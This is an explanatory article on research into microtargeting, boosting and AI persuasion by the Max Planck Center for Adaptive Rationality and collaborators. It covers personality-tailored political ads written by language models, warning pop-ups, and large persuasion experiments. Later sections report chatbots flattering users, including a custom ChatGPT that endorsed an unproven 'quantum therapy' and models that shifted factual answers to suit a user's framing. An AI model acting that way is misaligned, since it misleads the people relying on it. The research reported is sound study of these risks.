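# Generative AI and persuasion in the work of the Max Planck Center for Adaptive Rationality

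## The Center and its research on targeted advertising before chatbots

The Center for Adaptive Rationality (ARC) is a research center of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Its researchers study how people decide under uncertainty, including which rules of thumb they use, how they search for information and learn, and when groups do better than their individual members. According to the institute's *Research Centers* page, the center's practical aim is to help citizens, patients, doctors and policy makers make better decisions. In recent years ARC has also studied the internet and then large language models, which are AI systems trained on text to write and converse, such as those behind ChatGPT. Many of the concepts and worries its members brought to language models come from their earlier work on targeted advertising, most of it published in 2020 and 2021.

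The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development since 2012, heads ARC. According to his *Research profile and short bio*, Stefan Herzog leads the research area on boosting decision making and is one of Hertwig's deputies. Anastasia Kozyreva, whose background is in philosophy, has led the area "Cognition in Online Environments" since 2023, according to her institute staff page. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, a physicist by training, now runs a junior research group at TU Dresden, and the institute lists him as a visiting researcher.

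Stephan Lewandowsky holds a chair in cognitive psychology at the University of Bristol. He is not a member of ARC, but he has written many papers on the online world with Hertwig's team, and his Bristol group later ran the main experiments on political ads written by language models. Iyad Rahwan, whose doctorate was in artificial intelligence, directs the Center for Humans and Machines (CHM). CHM is part of the same Berlin institute as ARC, and the two centers have worked together on several later papers on AI.

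From 2021 to 2025 the Berlin and Bristol researchers also worked with Northeastern University on "Reclaiming Individual Autonomy and Democratic Discourse Online", a project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. Hertwig, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen led ARC's part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Third-Party Funding* overview describes the goal as finding ways to "rebalance human and algorithmic decision making".

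### Manipulation, autonomy and boosting

*Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) sets out most of the vocabulary. Microtargeting means customizing advertisements to individuals, using personal characteristics that software extracts from their digital traces. Advertisers have always picked their audiences, for instance by keeping toy commercials out of the late evening. But with microtargeting, two people can see different messages about the same product or candidate, and neither knows what the other saw.

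The three authors distinguish manipulation from coercion, which removes every option but one, and from persuasion, which works openly. Manipulation leaves the options in place but interferes with the decision by covertly exploiting a person's weaknesses. An ad that happens to suit an extravert is therefore not manipulative unless it is covert and exploits a vulnerability. The authors define autonomy as control over one's own decisions, including a sense of authorship and an ability to identify with the motives behind a choice, so a person can lose autonomy even when all the options remain.

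ARC's preferred remedy is boosting. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) define boosts as interventions that improve people's competences to make informed choices in line with their own goals. They contrast this with nudging, the better-known approach of Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, in which a policy maker changes the setting of a choice to shift behavior in a predictable direction without removing any options. For example, automatic enrollment in a pension plan is a nudge that leads people to save more by making saving the default, whether or not they have learned anything about saving.

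One of Herzog and Hertwig's examples shows how a boost differs from a nudge. A doctor knows that 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis, that 80% of patients with sepsis show certain symptoms, and that 10% of patients without it show them too. It is hard to see from these percentages how likely a patient with the symptoms is to have sepsis. The boost is to teach the doctor to picture 100 patients instead. Ten have sepsis, and 8 of those show the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 show them as well. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47%, have sepsis. The doctor can repeat the exercise with any other test long after the training has ended, whereas behavior tends to go back to what it was once a nudge is removed.

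This contrast reflects an old dispute in psychology. Nudging grew out of research on systematic errors in human judgment. Researchers in Hertwig's tradition hold that simple rules of thumb often serve people well under uncertainty, and that people can learn better ones. There is also a practical reason to build people's competences online. A nudge needs a well-meaning designer who controls the setting, and on the internet companies whose interests differ from their users' mostly have that control. Kozyreva and colleagues argue that platforms can override a default setting more easily than a competence.

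Boosting takes attention and effort, as its advocates acknowledge. Herzog and Hertwig think it is unlikely to work for people who lack the ability or motivation to learn. They also warn against shifting responsibility from companies to individuals, and they want boosts alongside regulation, which is often slow. Nudges and boosts are also harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. In the 2020 glossary, a fact-check label is an "educative" nudge, while a pop-up with information about a source is a boost.

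### Why a weak ad can still be a problem

In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) accept that one ad may have only a small effect on one person. They still object to microtargeting, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how well it works.

Platforms infer traits that users never disclosed, such as sexual orientation, and advertisers can then use those traits without the users' knowledge or consent. According to research that Kozyreva and colleagues review, 300 Facebook likes are enough for an algorithm to judge someone's personality more accurately than the person's spouse does. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which about three in four Americans were unaware that Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits. People who do not know that such a profile exists cannot take it into account when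 an ad seems unusually relevant to them.

This leads to unequal knowledge, and the gap grows because platforms constantly refine their methods while users learn little about them. Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button offered only superficial information, and only to people who asked for it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues call this "nominal transparency", meaning disclosure that satisfies a rule without anyone checking whether users can understand or act on it.

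Targeted political ads also let a candidate promise one thing to one group and the opposite to another. Because only the chosen audience sees each message, opponents cannot rebut it. This harms public debate more than the individual reader, who may have been given a good argument.

Online political ads generate billions of impressions, so even a tiny average effect could matter in a close race. Kozyreva and colleagues point to an experiment in which Facebook showed users an "I voted" button. People who also saw the faces of friends who had clicked it were 0.39% more likely to vote than people who saw a plain message or no message. The experiment tested social pressure, not microtargeting, but it shows how a platform can produce a small effect across a very large population.

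Unlike the objections about secrecy, the argument from scale depends on targeted ads having at least a small persuasive effect, and the evidence available in 2021 was mixed. In field studies on Facebook, people were more likely to buy a product when the ad matched their level of extraversion, though other researchers disputed whether the design of those studies could show this. Other work found that matched ads drew more engagement without consistently changing attitudes to the product. One study of political ads found an effect on attitudes and voting intentions. A former employee of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, reported that the firm aimed fear-based messages at people who scored high on neuroticism, but this testimony does not establish how many votes the messages changed.

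### What people accept

ARC and Bristol researchers surveyed representative online samples in three countries to find out whether the public shares these objections. Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and Herzog ran the survey in autumn 2019, with 1,065 respondents in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States, and the team published the results in 2021.

In Germany and Great Britain, 61% of respondents found personalized political advertising unacceptable, as did 51% in the United States. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the American figure is better read as an even split than as a majority. But at least 77% in each country accepted personalized recommendations for films and music, and as many accepted them for shopping. Respondents disliked the use of sensitive information, and 71% of Germans, 59% of Britons and 49% of Americans objected to personalization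 based on their political views.

Attitudes also hardly differed between left and right, even in the United States, which suggests that rules on political targeting could find support across parties. Between 64% and 75% of respondents, depending on the country, found personalized services more acceptable than the collection of both the data and the personal information those services rely on. The researchers call this an "acceptability gap" and offer two explanations. People may value both convenience and privacy and live with the conflict, or they may not realize how much data the services need, in which case their continued use of a service is weak evidence of consent.

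### Teaching people to recognize a targeted ad

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues then tested a boost based on research on "inoculation" against misinformation, in which people learn how a misleading technique works before they encounter it. Here the technique was targeting ads by personality, specifically extraversion. The final samples of the two experiments included 828 women in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 40. All participants were women because the ads came from an earlier study of beauty advertising aimed at women.

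In the first experiment, with 284 women, one group answered eight questions about extraversion. Each woman in this group then saw, for at least a minute, whether she was an extravert or an introvert and how many of 100 random people were more extraverted or introverted than she was. The control group went through the same procedure with a questionnaire about how readily they engage with technology. All the women then saw ten ads in random order, five designed for extraverts, with slogans such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts, with slogans such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show". For each ad, they said whether it was targeted at them. An answer was correct if a woman said yes to an ad designed for her personality type or no to an ad designed for the other type.

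The control group got 64% of the ads right and the group with the extraversion feedback got 90%, where guessing would give 50%. A randomly chosen woman from the feedback group had a 78% chance of being more accurate than a randomly chosen woman from the control group.

The study's design inflates the 90% figure. Answers were scored against the extraversion questionnaire, which sorted each woman into one type or the other at the 50th percentile, and the boosted group had just read their results on screen. Women in the control group had to work out their own type. This is hard for someone near the middle, and moderately extraverted women in the control group did do poorly. But the gain also appeared among women with a clear-cut personality, so seeing the label is probably not the whole explanation.

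The second experiment, with 544 participants, tested components of the boost. Nobody received feedback before judging the ads. Some women only read a description of extraversion, which hinted at what the advertisers were targeting. Others read the description and also filled in the questionnaire. Two control groups did the same with the technology scale.

| What participants did before judging the ads | Ads judged correctly | 95% credible interval |
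|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | |
| Extraversion questionnaire with feedback | 90% | 85–94% |
| Technology questionnaire with feedback | 64% | 53–73% |
| *Experiment 2* | | |
| Extraversion description and questionnaire, no feedback | 83% | 76–88% |
| Extraversion description only | 72% | 62–80% |
| Technology description and questionnaire, no feedback | 67% | 57–77% |
| Technology description only | 70% | 61–77% |

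Reading about extraversion made almost no difference (72%, against 70% for women who read about something irrelevant). Answering questions about oneself helped by about 10 percentage points over the description alone, with a credible interval of 2 to 20 points. This is the more convincing of the two experiments, because these women had to draw their own conclusion about their personality. But without feedback, the questionnaire made no difference for moderately extraverted women, who seem to have needed someone to tell them how extraverted they were.

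Reading a plain description of the targeted trait did not help people see that an ad was aimed at them. This matters for transparency rules, because a page listing the data that Google or Facebook holds may not help either. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not test such pages and treat the question as open. They suggest that independent apps and websites, or even a printed flyer, could offer self-reflection tools without a platform's cooperation.

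A tool of that kind would have to cover many traits besides extraversion. It would also have to work on people who are not looking for signs of targeting. The instructions in both experiments told the women that the ads targeted different personality types, but advertisers do not tell people this.

A larger limitation is that both experiments measured whether the women detected targeted ads, but not whether they liked the ads less afterwards or were less inclined to buy. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues leave to future research how far improved detection protects people. They cite a separate finding that offers some hope, that ads lose some of their effect when people discover that the advertiser used their data in ways they consider unacceptable. But a woman could recognize that an ad was made for someone like her and still want the product. Lewandowsky's group in Bristol later tested that possibility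 directly by attaching warnings to political ads.

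## Political ads rewritten by language models for each personality

A warning about targeted ads is only worth testing if targeting gives advertisers some advantage, and in 2021 the evidence on that was mixed. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Lewandowsky's group in Bristol therefore first asked whether people find political ads more persuasive when the ads suit their personality, and whether a language model can write such ads automatically (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024). All three work at Bristol, not at ARC, and Almog Simchon also has a post at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel.

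### From a Facebook ad to two rewrites

The experiments used a single trait, openness to experience. People high in openness seek novelty and self-examination, while people low in openness are more comfortable with the familiar and traditional.

To match ads to people, the researchers scored each ad for openness using a model the Bristol group had built earlier, which estimates what sort of reader a text attracts. *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, a set of slides by Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues, reports that the model's predictions for new texts correlate only weakly with readers' traits, at between 0.08 and 0.19. An ad's score is therefore a weak predictor of who will like it.

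The first two studies used 10 real political ads from a pool of 1,552 that Facebook users in the UK saw between December 2019 and December 2021. British participants, 440 in the first study and 804 in the second, rated how persuasive they found each ad by answering six questions on a scale from 1 to 5. They then answered 12 questions about their openness.

The key measure is the matching score, the absolute difference between the two openness scores:

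matching score = |z(person's openness) − z(ad's openness)|

z is the number of standard deviations above or below average. Suppose a woman's openness is 1.0 standard deviation above average. An ad 0.8 above average gives a score of |1.0 − 0.8| = 0.2, a close match, while an ad 1.5 below average gives |1.0 − (−1.5)| = 2.5, a poor match. A higher score means a worse match, despite the score's name, so if matching helps, ratings should fall as the score rises. The analysis also adjusts for the openness of the person and of the ad, in case open people rate everything higher.

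For the other two studies, the researchers gave the ads to GPT-3 and ChatGPT, two of OpenAI's language models. Each prompt defined openness and asked the model to rephrase the ad to appeal to people high or low in the trait. One original in the slides reads "Vaccines should be available to everyone, everywhere. Tell Boris Johnson to take action." The high-openness version invites readers to "experience the extraordinary and join the global movement", and the low-openness version tells them to "take the traditional approach". The low-openness version also changes the content of the ad by urging readers to get vaccinated themselves, which the original did not do.

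The researchers then ran the rewrites through the scoring model. The high- and low-openness versions from GPT-3 barely differed in score (0.07 standard deviations), but those from ChatGPT differed clearly (0.51). The researchers picked the 10 pairs that differed most for each language model and had about 800 new participants per model rate one randomly chosen version from each pair.

| Ads | Change in rating per unit of mismatch | 95% confidence interval |
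|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook ads, first study | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Real Facebook ads, second study | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | −0.01 (p = 0.057) | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

Based on the −0.08 from the second study, the woman in the example would rate the poorly matched ad about 0.18 points lower than the well-matched one. The effect for ChatGPT's ads is less than half as large, and the effect for GPT-3's ads falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

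Simchon and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's better result to its being the more powerful model. They may be right, but ChatGPT was also told to make the ad slightly more persuasive to the target group without overselling, and this extra instruction could explain some of the difference. The real ads promoted different causes, so an open-minded reader may have preferred an ad for its cause rather than its wording. Because each pair of rewrites covers the same topic, the ChatGPT study is probably the better test of tailoring, even though its effect is smaller.

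### The estimate of 2,490 people per 100,000

Simchon and colleagues call their effects "rather small" but argue that small effects matter at scale. They simulated 100,000 responses and estimated that an ad that perfectly matched people's personalities would persuade 2,490 more of them than an ad with the median mismatch. Going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more.

The paper does not name the study whose effect went into this simulation, but a rough calculation points to the real ads. In their next experiments, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of ads from the same pool. The ratings averaged about 2.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.26. If ratings are normally distributed with those values, and the median mismatch is about 0.95 (as it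 would be for two unrelated standardized scores), the real ads' effect of −0.08 moves about 2,400 people in 100,000 across the midpoint of the scale, while ChatGPT's −0.03 moves about 900. The larger published figure, 11,405, also fits the real ads, because getting it from the ChatGPT effect would require a worst mismatch of about 12 standard deviations, which is unrealistic.

So the 2,490 almost certainly describes ads that people wrote, and the equivalent for AI-written ads is probably below 1,000.

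The simulation counts a person as "persuaded" when their rating of the ad crosses 3, the midpoint of the scale, so neither number is a count of votes. Someone who moves from 2.9 to 3.1 is included, whatever they now think of the party or the cause. Simchon and colleagues point out that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections, but their data cannot show whether a change in ad ratings would change votes.

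Carrella and colleagues defend the use of ratings, citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say a message is and their attitudes or intentions. They acknowledge critics' objection that a correlation across individuals does not show that the message a group rates higher also changes more minds. Some evidence counters this objection, including a study in which anti-vaping ads that people rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later, but researchers have not settled the question. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, and cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

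### Better than a mismatched ad, or better than a good one?

The four studies compare ads that match a person's personality with ads that match it less well. A campaign deciding whether to pay for targeting would be choosing between targeted ads and the best single ad it can write for everyone. The Bristol experiments did not include such an ad, so in principle their whole effect could come from mismatched ads putting people off.

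Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), of the Oxford Internet Institute, included the missing comparison in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They had GPT-4 write a 200-word argument for each of several thousand Americans on one of four issues, such as support for NATO or sanctions on China. Some people got an argument based on one to nine of their own attributes, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Others got an argument based on false attributes, or one written without personal data. A control group read nothing. All 8,587 participants then reported how far they agreed with the position, so the study measured their opinion on the issue rather than their view of the message.

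Averaged over the issues, the generic argument raised agreement by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 and the falsely tailored one by 3.12. The difference between the tailored and generic arguments was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), but on China and NATO the generic argument was significantly more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to more attributes made no detectable difference.

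These results conflict with the Bristol ones less than they first appear to. If Hackenburg and Margetts had compared only correct with false tailoring, they would have seen matching add 1.7 points, in the same direction as the Bristol effect but significant only on NATO. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) shows a similar pattern in two studies of AI-written donation appeals. Falsely personalized appeals did worst in both studies, while correctly personalized ones beat generic ones in only one. Bad matches seem to reduce persuasion more reliably than good matches increase it.

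The kind of personal data used could also explain the difference. Jacob Teeny and the psychologist Sandra Matz raised this objection in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) answer in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They argued that GPT-4 had not personalized the messages enough, and that a null result was to be expected from "simple sociodemographics" when other studies used rich psychological characteristics. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had found that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than non-personalized ones, across seven sub-studies totaling 1,788 people.

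Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point. Their participants had barely noticed the tailoring. Those who read a tailored message were only about 4 percentage points more likely than other participants to say that their message would suit someone somewhat similar to themselves. The researchers rejected the second point because party, age and race strongly shape political attitudes and are the data that campaigns actually hold. They also denied having concluded that personalization cannot work, and described their result as a likely lower bound.

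Other experiments offer some support for each side. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a human or GPT-4, and only some opponents had access to the participant's personal details. According to EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, there were 820 participants, and the details were limited to age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Even so, in the preliminary version that Carrella and colleagues cite, the odds of opinion change were 81.7% higher against a GPT-4 with those details than against a human, and the advantage was smaller without them. Simple demographics may therefore be enough for effective personalization when the model can use them in a live argument.

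However, tailored messages did no better than a single generic one in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). The study tailored messages to people's traits and beliefs, which is richer information than demographics.

Targeting sometimes beats a strong generic ad. In a study described in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing ads by one attribute, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the ad with the best expected result overall. The researchers chose an ad for each group rather than rewriting one ad for each person.

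### How much the message does by itself

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) gives the most precise estimate of what personalization adds. In the UK, 76,977 people took part in three experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The experiments again measured agreement with the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

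The team personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the person's initial opinion and their written explanation of it into the prompt. The others used this information and nine demographic and political details to train the model, or to train a second model that picked the most promising reply. None of the three methods used personality traits. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method in any study added more than 1 point. The confidence interval, 0.22 to 0.64, excludes zero, so the gain is real. Its small size weakens the argument that richer data would make personalization much more effective, since a person's own reasons for an opinion are about as relevant as personal data can be.

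Changes unrelated to the individual mattered more. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of this to the number of checkable claims the model makes. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Adapting an argument to the listener's moral values, which Simchon and colleagues had named as a promising extension of microtargeting, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

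Most of this evidence comes from conversations rather than ads. But the *Science* experiments also tested a single 200-word message from GPT-4o, the same for everyone who read about that issue, and it moved opinions by 6.1 points. Untailored messages also did well in product advertising. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written ads tailored to openness or neuroticism only matched human-written ones, with 51% of choices, while AI ads built on general appeals, such as authority or popularity, won 59%.

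Two papers from 2026, both by teams that included researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at how far this persuasive power extends. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between conditions.

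The experiment did not test personalization, so it does not show what personal data would have added. The paper leaves open the possibility that a long list of claims works because it is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, a model can get some of the benefit of targeting without knowing anything about the person.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behavior in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. A conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. Presenting facts about the issue changed attitudes most but was the least effective way to get signatures. A mixture of strategies produced the most signatures. The paper did not compare personalized with generic messages either, but Hackenburg and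 colleagues warn that such comparisons may mislead about behavior if they measure only attitudes. That warning applies to both the 0.43 points and the Bristol ratings.

### Warnings that an ad is targeted

The 2021 boosting study showed that people can learn to recognize an ad aimed at their personality, but it did not show whether recognizing it protects them. Carrella and colleagues tested a more direct approach, in which software identifies such ads and tells the user. Three of the four authors are at Bristol, and the fourth, Simchon, was by then listed only at Ben-Gurion University. The study used real Facebook ads from the same pool as before, shown without images. A language model scored the ads for openness but did not write them.

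The three studies had 666, 432 and 669 participants, all from the top or bottom 30% on openness so that the researchers could clearly tell which ads suited them. Each participant rated 10 ads that targeted their personality and 5 that did not. A pop-up covered 5 of the targeted ads, chosen at random, until the participant closed it. In the second and third studies, the pop-up carried a warning that the ad seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you", probably as a result of psychological microtargeting. The third study repeated the second with people who had never taken part in the group's experiments.

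| | Study 1 | Study 2a | Study 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 666 | 432 | 669 |
| Advantage of targeted over non-targeted ads (points on a 5-point scale) | 0.215 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| Change in rating with a pop-up | −0.026 | −0.033 | −0.063 |
| Power to detect a 5% reduction | 99.5% | 94.6% | 99.1% |

Targeted ads scored higher in every study, and the pop-up made little difference. The pop-up's effect was statistically significant only in Study 2b, and barely so (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues also tested whether the effect was small enough to ignore, and concluded that it was in all three studies.

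The power figures mean that the studies would almost certainly have detected a 5% drop in persuasiveness. But 5% of an average rating of about 2.7 is roughly 0.13 points, which is most of the advantage that targeting gave. The threshold for "small enough to ignore" was almost as large, at 0.126 points. The studies are therefore good evidence that the pop-up did not cancel the advantage, as the paper's title says, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. In Study 2b, the best estimate is that it removed over a third of the advantage.

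The setting may also have made the warning less alarming than it would be in real life. Participants knew that the researchers were using their answers to earlier surveys, whereas people object most to data that companies collect or infer without their knowledge. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may also have taken the pop-up as a recommendation that the ad suited them. The outcome was again perceived persuasiveness, and a warned user might still call an ad persuasive but be less willing to click on it or share it.

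Even with these reservations, the result weakens the case that detecting targeted ads is enough. The pop-up told participants which ads were targeted, and they still preferred those ads. That is also a problem for rules that rely on disclosure, such as parts of the EU's AI Act. Carrella and colleagues propose combining pop-ups with boosting, so that people learn why an ad appeals to them as well as being told that it might.

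This kind of warning also depends on the ad matching the reader, so a generic message from a language model would not trigger it. In the experiments that directly compared generic and matched messages, the generic message accounted for most of the persuasive effect.

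## Personalized chatbots, AI-made misinformation and delegated cheating

Conversations with chatbots, unlike political ads, usually start from what the user asks. Someone who distrusts a medical treatment may ask only about its dangers, and an agreeable chatbot may list them without mentioning the benefits. Between 2023 and 2025, ARC researchers and their collaborators wrote four papers on how language models could distort what people believe, individually or as a society. They present arguments rather than experiments. A fifth paper, on people who get AI to cheat for them, reports experiments.

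### Chatbots that agree with their users

Hypercustomization is a generative AI system's continuous tailoring of its answers to a user's stated and inferred preferences. In *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Hypercustomization Capabilities* (2025), Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues argue that it can reinforce false beliefs and worsen political polarization. Of the seven authors, Ezequiel Lopez-Lopez and Herzog work at ARC, Levin Brinkmann at CHM, Christoph Abels at the University of Potsdam, and Dawn Holford and Lewandowsky at Bristol. Jason Burton works at Copenhagen Business School and has a second post at the Berlin institute.

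Chatbots are tailored through training, fine-tuning and prompting. During training, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly, which tends to make it agreeable. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, can turn a general model into a more specific one, such as a warm companion. The user's messages and any standing instructions then shape each reply. Unlike a social media feed, which can only select from existing posts, a chatbot can write something new for one user in a private conversation.

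Five of the same researchers, none of them from CHM, give an example in *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2025). They wrote lines for a hypothetical patient who fears conventional treatment and is drawn to "quantum therapy", which lacks scientific support. They tried the conversation on the standard ChatGPT and on a custom version they had set up with OpenAI's own tool to be a friendly and engaging companion. The standard version was sympathetic but explained how to check whether the therapy was credible. The custom version encouraged the patient and raised no doubts, although nobody had instructed it to endorse unproven treatments.

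So a chatbot's safeguards are easy to weaken. But the example has no participants and cannot show how often this happens or whether real patients would believe the chatbot.

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tübingen looked at the first of these questions. They put 160 prompts to six models, ten times each. In half of the prompts, the user stated a belief and then asked a yes-or-no question about it. For example, one user might believe that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and another that they do not. A model that ignored these beliefs would give both users the same answer, and would therefore agree with users half the time. Agreement above 50% means that the stated belief influenced the answer. In the other half, the user also told the model to look for evidence that supported or challenged the belief. The models systematically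 adapted their answers to the user's framing, even on factual topics.

An agreeable answer does harm only if the user takes it as evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers how an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, would respond to a chatbot that keeps confirming them. In a made-up example, a user thinks an idea is as likely to be right as wrong, and assumes that the chatbot endorses 80% of right ideas and 20% of wrong ones. If the chatbot endorses the idea, the user should become 80% confident, and a second endorsement that the user treats as independent raises this to 94%. But if the chatbot endorses everything, its endorsement is not evidence, and the user, who reasoned correctly from a false assumption, should have stayed at 50%. The paper also reports an online experiment in which people tried to discover a rule while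 talking to an AI agent, and concludes that such conversations can leave people with beliefs far from reality.

This mechanism requires no personal data beyond the question. It is also compatible with the finding that personalization added only 0.43 percentage points to an AI's persuasive effect. That experiment measured how far an AI could move people toward an assigned position, whereas the worry about hypercustomization is that a chatbot will keep people in the position they already hold.

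How much people use a chatbot may affect them more than the personal data it stores. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a survey-based profile for another, and neither for the third. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed more than personalization did, though personalization had some effect on how people sought advice and what they disclosed. The study was short and did not test false beliefs, but it suggests that much of a chatbot's effect on users would remain if it stored less data.

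In July 2026, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced a related finding that even small changes to the algorithms that select content for social media feeds can shape what people come to believe.

Abels and colleagues name four obstacles to reducing the risks of hypercustomization. Outsiders cannot see how the systems work, and they know little about what happens between a system and its users. Users rely on the systems too much. Warning messages are largely ineffective, as the Bristol pop-ups were against targeted ads.

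To deal with the secrecy, Abels and colleagues recommend black-box testing, in which testers send a system many prompts and record the answers without access to its inner workings. Public repositories would hold the test data, and online platforms would let users report how the systems behave. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues add boosts for users. One is to ask about a treatment's benefits and then about its risks, to see how much the wording changes the answer. Another is to give the chatbot a standing instruction to include well-supported views that differ from the user's own.

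Lopez-Lopez and colleagues did not test these boosts, and the research on search engines that they review is only partly encouraging. In one study, cues about how well a search result reflected the consensus made people's choice of results less one-sided, but did not change how they took in the information. Asking a chatbot for the other side is also risky, because Adas and colleagues found that explicit instructions could sway models even on settled facts. A user who asks for the case against something true may well get one. A standing instruction to provide good evidence is probably safer than one to disagree.

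### AI-made misinformation and the 2024 elections

An agreeable chatbot can mislead people without anyone intending it, whereas disinformation is false content spread on purpose. In *Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation*, Feuerriegel, DiResta and colleagues (2023) called on researchers to help counter disinformation produced by AI. The four-page comment makes an argument and reports no experiment. Lorenz-Spreen, then at ARC, is the only one of its seven authors from either Berlin center. The others worked at universities in Germany and the United States.

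The comment appeared in November 2023, during a cycle of elections in which nearly half the world's population could vote. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that widespread fears of serious damage from AI overestimated its influence on the 2024 elections, and that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. These fears included that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and easier to personalize, and that people would no longer know what was real.

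Their case rests partly on how hard it is to change votes by any means. A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on vote choice in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. When another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, it found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. Even so, more than $15 billion went into campaigns for the 2024 American elections.

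This is strong evidence against large effects, but not against small ones. Simon and Altay also cite an eight-month online campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters, which produced small differences in turnout. Kozyreva and colleagues argued in 2020 that a tiny effect could decide a close race, and differences this small would be enough to support that argument. AI could also change a few thousand votes in an election without having a visible effect.

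In their essay, Simon and Altay doubted that AI-driven microtargeting would achieve much. Hackenburg and colleagues' later finding that personalization produced only a tiny gain in persuasion supports this view. But Simon and Altay also wrote that mass persuasion is hard "regardless of the tools employed". That claim is less convincing now that later experiments have found that AI can change opinions more effectively than professional canvassers and make people more likely to sign real petitions.

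However, the people in those experiments had agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Simon and Altay give the difficulty of reaching an audience as another reason for doubt. The experiments make it much more plausible that AI could influence an election, but they don't show that it influenced the ones in 2024.

### What chatbots could do to shared knowledge

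Chatbots could make groups less intelligent even if they mislead nobody. Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems better than its members could alone, and it often depends on the members thinking differently. Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 10. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average estimate has a typical error of 1. But if everyone consults the same chatbot, which accounts for half of the variance in their errors, the average has a typical error of about 7, even though each person is as accurate as before.

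*How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is a review of arguments and evidence about the risks and benefits of language models for groups, from teams to whole societies. Its 28 authors include Hertwig, Lopez-Lopez and Zoe Rahwan from ARC and Brinkmann from CHM, but many, such as Joshua Becker of University College London, belong to neither center.

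The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* lists some familiar benefits of these models, including translation and writing help, which let more people join a discussion on equal terms. Models can also speed up the search for ideas, add information to a debate, summarize opinions and help a group find common ground.

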